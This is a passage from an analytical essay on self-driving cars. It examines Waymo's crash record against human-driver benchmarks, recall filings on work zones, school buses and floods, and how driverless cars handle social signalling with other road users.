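Each driver could face each scene only once. Schumann and colleagues used only people's first responses in the right-turn scenario, because behaviour changed once people began to expect trouble. Even with this limit, about 40 drivers in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80 per cent correct to 50 per cent.

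The second result would weaken the case for general understanding the most. If people can handle new scenes by matching them to patterns they already know, a car with enough patterns might be able to do the same.

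## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

Simulator studies suggest that a car could avoid more crashes than people do without understanding more than they do. Waymo's cars have driven far enough with nobody at the wheel to test this on real streets, and they crash much less often than human drivers in the same places. This is the strongest evidence that careful engineering, with limits on where and in what conditions the cars drive, can be enough for safe self-driving.

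### Waymo's figures

Waymo had logged 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025, meaning miles with no human driver or safety operator in the car. The total reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's online safety hub. There, Waymo compares crashes on those miles with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions reported on the hub.

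| Crashes with | Benchmark, to Dec 2025 | Waymo | Reduction | Benchmark, to June 2026 | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | 92% | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment | 278 | 48 | 83% | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 666 | 122 | 82% | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that other people caused, and injuries to people outside the Waymo.

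Three serious crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. The count was also three at the end of 2025, so Waymo recorded no serious crashes in the next 100 million miles, when average drivers would have had about 20. The recent count may be slightly too low, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

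The figures cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They leave out newer service areas such as Dallas and Houston, which Waymo opened to everyone in August 2026.

### How the human benchmark works

Raw crash counts would make driverless cars look terrible. Until June 2025 their operators had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact that caused damage, however slight. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes, leaving aside those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such bumps. Waymo therefore concentrates on more serious crashes and calculates the benchmark in five steps:

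1. Collect police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its cars in this way, so the human rate must too.
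3. Allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA puts these at 32 per cent of the total, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. It makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.
5. Multiply the resulting rate by Waymo's mileage.

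Steps 3 and 4 both raise the benchmark. We can see by how much using *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated injury crash rates for human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024 without either adjustment. The table lists their rates beside Waymo's, in injury crashes per million miles.

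| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS human rate | Reduction against Waymo's benchmark | Reduction against the IIHS rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | 63% |

In Phoenix, dividing the IIHS rate by 0.68 gives 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's benchmark. In San Francisco the same correction gives only 1.87, so most of the gap there must come from location. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars mostly drive.

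Waymo's adjustments are sensible, but the headline figure depends heavily on them, as the large San Francisco adjustment shows. The last column is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo because it leaves out unreported injuries from human drivers' crashes and makes no distinction between a quiet suburb and downtown San Francisco. Waymo's cars still have about half as many injury crashes as human drivers in that column, or fewer.

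### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues also counted Waymo's crashes themselves. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes that various companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They concluded that 22 per cent would or might have led to a police report.

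Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes, in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

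The method relies on judgement, and the descriptions are often vague. But the researchers probably erred against Waymo, because they counted every doubtful case, though the police were involved in only 42 per cent of them. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment published by Waymo that the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions.

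### Which crashes become rarer

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, divided the crashes in Waymo's first 56.7 million miles into 11 types. The study, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96 per cent. The hub now applies the same method to nearly five times as many miles:

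| Type of injury crash | Benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers in the kinds of crash that depend most on the car's own behaviour. A car that never speeds and has no driver to get drunk or look at a phone will seldom run a red light or hit a tree, but it can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

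Mitchell's worry that needless braking leads to rear-end crashes looks less serious given this record. Such crashes probably still happen, but not often enough to give Waymo more rear-end crashes than human drivers have.

Driverless cars also seem to handle left turns well, a manoeuvre that Levy and Murnane expected to be too hard for computers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from all driverless operators with the mix among human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share for driverless cars. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and one of the checks could not rule out misclassification as the cause of the difference, but the finding agrees with Waymo's low crash rate at intersections.

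Other people also cause most of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes, and possibly to five more. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes typical crashes, such as one in which a car passing on the left hit a Waymo waiting at a stop sign.

### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo made a different comparison by counting third-party liability claims. People make these claims against the insurer of a driver they hold responsible for damage or injury. The claims are better evidence of fault than police reports, and they don't depend on anyone calling the police.

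An early study of 3.8 million driverless miles found no injury claims and 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers. In the next study, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property-damage claims, 88 per cent fewer than the 78 or so that human drivers would have had. It had two injury claims, 92 per cent fewer than the human figure of about 26.

The second study also shows that newer equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road, and so have better brakes and safety features, but when the researchers compared them only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

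### Why deaths are harder to compare

Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and about 42,500 people died on the roads. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would lead to 3.6 deaths. But this rate counts each death once, while a fatal collision between two cars belongs on both drivers' records. The IIHS data, which provide a better basis for comparison, show that human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Average drivers would therefore have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

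Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by June 2026, while average drivers would be expected to have about six over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than average drivers, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The expected number may be lower than six, because Waymo drives more on slow streets. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

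Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles such a test would take. If deaths occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet's rate is below $\lambda$, that chance has to be no more than 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}$$

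"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. It uses the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but it doesn't pass the test because its cars have been in fatal crashes. Leaving out the ones that other drivers caused would be fair only if the human rate left out such crashes too.

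Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent takes much longer. It requires about 96 deaths, because halving the random percentage error takes four times as many deaths. At the 2016 rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo drives a little over four million miles a week, so at its present size it would need about 40 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. They were right about deaths, but injuries are much more common, so Waymo could measure those sooner. Larger differences also take fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is really 80 per cent below the human rate, half a billion miles should be enough to show it, and the company could reach that total during 2027.

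Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, since alcohol can't impair software. Waymo also ran the simulations itself, so they aren't an independent test.

### The fatal crashes so far

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a review by the law firm Reyes Law, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026. The Waymo was empty in all three, and the review finds no proof that it caused any of them.

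The first happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A Waymo was stopped at a red light with another car behind it when, according to the company, an SUV hit them at high speed. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that the six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car; the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver.

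In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Yielding to the pedestrian was correct, so it is hard to see what better software would have done differently.

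In the third crash, in Dallas in August 2026, the car began slowing before anyone was in its path. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected a man entering the road on the far side, and that it slowed in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV then struck the man and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's path. He hit the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault.

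### Objections to the comparison

Quartz complains, among other things, that much of the evidence on Waymo's record comes from the company or its partners. Waymo chooses the methods and supplies the mileage figures, and its staff helped write the Swiss Re studies. But the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes the rest of its data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. The IIHS study is the best evidence against this complaint, although it also depends on Waymo's mileage figures.

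A more serious complaint is that the cars drive only on mapped city roads. The comparison excludes freeways, where about 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in these cities occurred. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison and has added none since California's order in November. On other roads, 48 per cent of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so slower roads could account for part of the reduction in injuries. Neither the Waymo figures nor the human ones cover much driving in snow.

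Empty cars account for another part of the difference, since about half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that 28 per cent of reportable driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of that gap. Airbag deployments are also 82 per cent lower, which empty cars can't explain because a Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

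Teoh and colleagues point out that the average driver is not a very demanding standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs.

### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and others

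Waymo is the only American operator with a record that outsiders can check in this way. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders need that mileage to work out how often a company's cars crash.

Tesla's results would be the most informative, because it relies on cameras and an end-to-end model, while Waymo uses overlapping sensors and separate safety checks. EVwire reported in November 2026 that Tesla had expanded its robotaxi area in Austin to about 440 square miles, but the size of a service area doesn't show how safe the cars are. A fair comparison would also need to separate Tesla's supervised miles from its driverless ones.

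Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened its ride service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, using vehicles with no steering wheel. The IIHS researchers found ten Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported, but none happened in driverless operation, so they don't show how safe the present service is.

Baidu's Apollo Go operates mainly in China, where American reporting rules don't apply. The company said it was providing 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, which would make it one of the largest services in the world. But a crash rate can't be calculated from the number of rides alone.

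Waymo's results may not apply to other companies. Cruise, for example, ended driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into the car's path. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could use the mileage Cruise had reported in California, but this was only about 750,000 driverless miles, far too few to draw firm conclusions about serious injuries.

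Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it looks only at the mix of crashes. Even when the largest operator is excluded, the driverless car hit the other vehicle in only a small minority of the more severe rear-end crashes. That is mildly encouraging, but a fleet could have a good mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

### Which reading the record settles

On the first reading, the claim is that a car needs general intelligence to crash less than people do inside a restricted operating domain. That is now false for ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. Waymo's cars still crash less than people do under a stricter benchmark, in an independent count and in a comparison with newer cars. Remote helpers are unlikely to explain the difference, since most crashes develop too quickly for anyone to answer a question from the car.

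Levesque's warning about averages is partly right. A very rare failure that affected many cars at once could be missing from a record of 271 million miles and still matter a great deal. But it would have to injure hundreds of people to offset the injury crashes that Waymo's cars have already avoided.

The extra miles still provide little evidence about whether driverless cars can drive safely anywhere (the second reading), and they don't settle whether the cars make mistakes that no competent person would make (the third). Most of the crashes that the cars avoid, compared with human drivers, are of familiar kinds, at intersections and on ordinary roads, where attention and patience matter more than understanding strange scenes.

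## Failures that a competent human driver would be unlikely to make

Crash rates are a poor guide to how well a car interprets a scene, because a car can misread the scene completely and still hit nothing. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote in May 2026 that a Waymo had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". Nobody was hurt, so the trip added nothing to the company's injury figures, but a human taxi driver who did the same would probably be fired.

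Incidents like this are the best evidence that driverless cars lack some kind of understanding. The most useful accounts of them are recall filings, in which a company recalling driving software in the United States has to tell NHTSA what went wrong and how it fixed the fault. Waymo writes its own filings, so they probably present its cars favourably, but they include causes that outsiders couldn't work out from a video.

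### Four possible causes

When a car does the wrong thing in a strange scene, the fault may lie in any of these:

- **Perception.** The software missed something in plain view, such as a row of cones.
- **Ranking.** It detected the cones but gave more weight to something that mattered less.
- **Information.** It needed a fact that nothing in view could supply, such as a closure round the next bend.
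- **Purpose.** It detected everything relevant but had no grasp of what the scene was for. Cones, for example, are there to keep traffic away from people working.

Only a failure of purpose is direct evidence that the car lacks understanding. Engineers can deal with the other failures by improving a detector, changing a weight or sending the car a message.

How much weight a driver gives an object is hard to separate from understanding its purpose, though. A person gives cones a lot of weight because they know why crews put them out. An engineer can make software give cones the same weight without that knowledge, and it will then behave correctly around them. The difference should appear when a crew closes a road with something other than cones.

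### Thirteen work-zone intrusions on three days

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into planned freeway works, and this happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars did not recognize the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

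On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the work zone, or both. Waymo does not name the other hazards, but one might have been a slow truck in the open lane, which a car could avoid by moving into the closed one.

The April failures look like perception failures, since the software missed signs that were there. They also involve missing information, because the closures were planned in advance and a roadworks feed could have put them on the car's map. The filing doesn't separate perception faults from ranking faults in May, so perception may have failed in some of the seven cars and ranking in others, or both may have failed in all seven.

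The filing also does not rule out that the car failed to understand why the crew was in the road. Engineers describe a fault in terms of the parts they can change. Driving software has a detector for work zones and a weight for hazards, but probably no part that represents why a crew is in the road. If the car lacked that knowledge, engineers would still record the fault as poor recognition of work zones or poor ranking of hazards.

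The software may not have been the only thing at fault on the passenger's trip. According to SFist (2026), a second video showed that a remote operator had taken over before the car went through the cones.

### The repair and the return to freeways

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, covering 3,871 cars. Its first filing, which it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, promised better software and "additional operational protocols" but gave few details. An amended version of 2 July describes the repair:

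- The software recognizes freeway work zones better.
- It gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards.
- The car slows down when the software detects that it may be in a work zone.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles, again when it may be in a work zone.
- Waymo identifies planned works better in advance, and remote staff can do more to help a car that gets into one.

This is a sensible list. It deals with perception, ranking and information, and slowing down makes a mistake less dangerous whatever the cause.

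Waymo's filing told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before the last car received the new software, but Holt and other reporters put the return on 29 July. Both dates are probably right, since the June date most likely refers to driving on freeways without public passengers. Public rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. Gizmodo quotes Waymo's statement that the July return included "areas with construction", so the company was not relying on its cars to avoid every work zone.

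### The November incidents and California's order

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past the Highway Patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

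On 11 November, California barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, but the order became public only on the 17th. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a Department of Motor Vehicles spokesman, who cited "recurring incursions" into places "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The incursions had continued despite the restriction and repairs that followed the events of 18 May.

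Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept when three cars were involved in one closure on one day. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order didn't cover. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order was still in force on 19 November, and the department had given no timetable.

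Waymo has not published a cause for either incident. On Highway 101, the fault could be any of the four. The Interstate 280 incident is better evidence that the software did not understand purpose, because the patrol cars were in plain view and a driver needed no further information to know that they were holding traffic back. But the software might instead have failed to recognize that the patrol cars were on duty, or put too much weight on making progress, and no one can tell from a video whether it was one of these or a failure to understand the scene.

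As worded, the June repair improved how the car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The officers on Interstate 280 were clearing debris where there were no roadworks, so the improvement may not have applied. A person who had learned to wait for police at roadworks would hardly need to be taught separately to wait for police clearing debris.

### Stopped school buses

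Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles began driving on too soon after correctly stopping for buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. While a car waited, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, so the car moved off to let the bus proceed. The problem first appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions.

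The car therefore perceived the bus and had the information it needed. It ranked getting out of the way above staying put because it misinterpreted what the bus was doing. A person who knows why a school bus puts out its stop arm would not think the bus driver was waiting for them to move. Of the official causes, this one comes closest to a failure to understand purpose.

A good objection to that reading is that the previous version of the software didn't make this mistake, even though it had no general understanding of school buses either. An update to one component broke the behaviour, as can happen with any software.

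Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Austin's school district had documented 19 of them by late November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Five happened after Waymo reassured the district about its software in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five could have involved cars that didn't have the fix yet.

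That excuse doesn't cover the later incidents. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That record is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and police don't cite every violation.

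At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software then sent remote staff a query, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The query suggests a weakness in the software's perception, but the car moved because a person gave it false information.

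### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in.

The car's perception worked at least in part. The simplest explanation is that the software gave the danger enough weight to slow the car but not enough to stop it. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, so the software may have weighed the two dangers incorrectly. It also had limited information, since neither a camera nor a person can easily judge the depth of brown water. People drive into floods too, so this mistake is less specific to machines than Waymo's others.

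Waymo first responded, on the same day, by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and in May the company was still developing a permanent remedy. The first restrictions were evidently not enough. About a week after announcing the recall, Waymo paused all service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooding, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026).

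### A towed pickup and a utility pole

Two older recalls involve no police, workers or children. One followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo coming up behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were minor and nobody was hurt.

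In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo explains that its software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that had its rear wheels turned and wasn't directly behind the tow truck. The software probably predicted that the vehicle would go where its wheels pointed. It detected the vehicle but didn't account for the tow truck pulling it, which a competent human driver would immediately understand.

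So the software lacked only a very small piece of common sense. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and had updated all 444 cars by 12 January 2024. The second collision is more troubling than the first because the same software repeated the mistake within minutes.

The clearest case of a car misranking a hazard is a Waymo that hit a wooden utility pole in May 2024 while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the perception system could give such a pole a low "damage score", so the car did not treat it as something to avoid. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. Waymo corrected both problems in its 672 cars within about two weeks.

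### Sorting the cases

The table puts each case to the four-way test. The second column follows the official account where there is one.

| Case | Most likely fault | What the record leaves open | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Perception | Information, since the works were planned | Cars entered other closures in May |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Perception, ranking or both | Purpose | Cars entered a closure in November |
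| Traffic break, November 2026 | No published cause | Perception, ranking or purpose | No fix announced |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Ranking, after a wrong prediction | Purpose | Most reported incidents came later |
| School bus, January 2026 | Information, from remote staff | Perception | Still under investigation |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Ranking | Information about the depth | Waymo paused service in two cities |
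| Towed pickup, December 2023 | Purpose, in a narrow sense | Whether the error was just in the motion model | No recurrence in the later filings |
| Utility pole, May 2024 | Ranking | Information, from the map | No recurrence in the later filings |

Waymo could settle several of these from its own logs, which should show whether the software labelled the cones as a closure, how much weight it gave them and what it predicted would be on the road beyond. If the software had marked the lane as closed with workers present and driven in anyway, the fault would be in how it ranked the closure against other factors. If it had recorded only seven separate cones and an empty lane, that would be good evidence that it did not understand what the cones were for.

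### How often people make the same mistakes

Waymo said in May that its cars safely pass work zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist. From 11 April to 18 May that would be at least 380,000 times, so the 13 intrusions amount to about one for every 29,000 passes. All 13 were on freeways, and the company's figure presumably includes small works on city streets, so the rate for freeway work zones alone would be higher.

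A rate per mile is easier to compare with human driving. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, with one known intrusion for every 7.7 million miles. If American drivers entered closed freeway work zones at that rate, it would happen about 410,000 times a year. The actual human number is unclear, because many work-zone crashes probably happen in the queue outside the closure, and an intrusion that harms nobody may go unrecorded. People may well intrude as often as Waymo's cars do. However, the cars' rate per freeway mile was higher than one in 7.7 million, since most of their driving is on city streets.

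All 13 intrusions that Waymo lists fell on three days, five on one and seven on another. Drunk or distracted drivers err largely independently of one another, so their intrusions should be scattered over time. But a closure that confuses one Waymo is likely to confuse the next, and a road crew would then face one car after another.

The comparison with human drivers is more favorable to Waymo for school buses. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo moved. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass stopped buses, but the recall filing gives no figures. The filing also doesn't give the number of buses Waymo's cars encountered, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with that of human drivers.

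Passing a stopped school bus is therefore a weak example of something only a machine would do, but the reason behind it was still odd. People who pass a bus may be impatient, not looking or unsure of the law. Few would stop, watch the stop arm come out and then conclude that they had to get out of the bus's way.

### Missing common sense or different weaknesses

Critics such as Raichelgauz and Marcus take odd failures as a sign that the cars lack some general ability. One reply is that people and machines have different weaknesses. A driver who reads a text message for five seconds at 65 mph travels about 480 feet without looking at the road. That lapse would seem bizarre to anyone used to machines that never look away, but people don't take it as evidence that the driver doesn't understand what a road is.

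The reply is convincing for the pole and the flood. The error with the pole was a wrong number, the damage score, and the error with the flood was much like that of a person who misjudges deep water. The reply is also fairly convincing for the towed pickup, because the software lacked a fact about towing and engineers supplied it within weeks.

It is much less convincing for work zones. Someone who understood that a closure sign, a line of cones and a row of patrol cars all mean the road is closed would get all three right, or at least not need to learn each separately. Waymo's cars failed at all three within seven months, as one would expect if they had learned to recognize closures by appearance without understanding their purpose.

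Exposure could also explain the pattern. Waymo had only recently begun carrying the public on freeways, where closures are probably the most common unusual event. A system with several unrelated weaknesses would show most of them there, around closures. To distinguish between these explanations, Waymo or a regulator would have to test the cars on closures that engineers had not prepared them for, perhaps marked with flares or a parked truck instead of cones.

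A car might pass even that test without general intelligence, since it would need only limited common sense about closed roads. The work-zone record supports the claim that Waymo's cars lacked some of that common sense.

### When a repaired failure returns

The two repairs that seem to have held addressed faults that engineers could describe in physical terms, namely a pole with certain properties and a vehicle towed at a certain angle. Poles are common, so the lack of another pole recall is reasonable evidence that the first repair worked. Badly angled tows are so rare that the second repair could be ineffective without anyone noticing.

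The failures that recurred involved road closures and stopped school buses, which take many forms and are recognized by people mainly by their purpose. The cases are very few, but the pattern fits Koopman's argument that fixing each surprise does little good when there are a great many kinds. How broadly engineers define a kind of surprise also matters. After April they worked on closures that crews had planned in advance, and after May on cones and hazard weights. Each repair was reasonable, but the next failure fell at least partly outside it.

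The June repair may have helped, even though cars entered a work zone again afterwards. Cars had entered work zones on three known days in about six months of public freeway service before the repair, and on one day in the 14 weeks after it. At the earlier rate, about 1.6 such days would be expected in 14 weeks, and the growing fleet would have raised that number. The difference is too small to show that the repair worked, since at the earlier rate there would be one such day or none about half the time. California's regulator didn't need to settle this, because its concern was whether workers were safe, and another day with three cars in a live work zone was enough to show that they weren't.

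The school-bus case shows two further limits of repairing faults one at a time. First, a repair can cause new failures, as when an update intended to improve the prediction of other road users created a dangerous error elsewhere. Second, separate faults can cause the same failure. Even if Waymo had perfectly fixed how the software handled the risk of blocking buses, the car in Austin would still have driven past the stop arms after the worker in Michigan answered no.

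## Dealing with pedestrians, police and other drivers

Road closures and stopped school buses are hard partly because a driver has to work out what other people want, and much ordinary driving is hard for the same reason. Traffic law settles who goes first in most encounters, but road users settle the rest by signalling to each other, mainly through the way they move. Recordings from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States show people signalling with gaps, speed, position, indicators and stops. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that road users combine these signals to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences.

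### Two cars on a narrow street

Suppose a car and a van approach each other on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one of them. Neither has priority, and there is an empty parking space on the car's side.

1. The car's driver slows down and steers toward the space. Slowing alone might mean that the driver is looking for a house number, but slowing and steering together amount to an offer to wait.
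2. The van's driver has also begun to slow down, so for a moment both drivers are offering to wait.
3. The car's driver pulls right into the space and flashes the headlights, which makes the offer plain.
4. The van's driver accepts by speeding up, and raises a hand in thanks while passing.

The van's driver has to guess the other driver's intention from cues that arrive one at a time. Suppose the van's driver first puts the chance that the car will wait at 50 per cent. If drivers who mean to wait are four times as likely to slow down at this point as drivers who don't, the chance rises to 80 per cent when the car slows. If they are also nine times as likely to steer into a space, and the two cues are independent, the chance rises to 97 per cent when the car does that too.

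A correct guess can still come too late. If the van's driver takes several seconds to accept, the car's driver may conclude that the van is waiting and pull out again.

### What video of self-driving cars shows

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth, Eric Laurier and other researchers study these exchanges by analyzing video of traffic moment by moment. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen applied this method to 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while testing self-driving cars. They found that the cars had particular trouble deciding when to yield and recognizing when somebody was yielding to them.

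*Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes a family of four waiting at the kerb to cross a residential street. A driverless car slowed down as it approached, and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family stepped into the road, the car started moving and they had to jump back.

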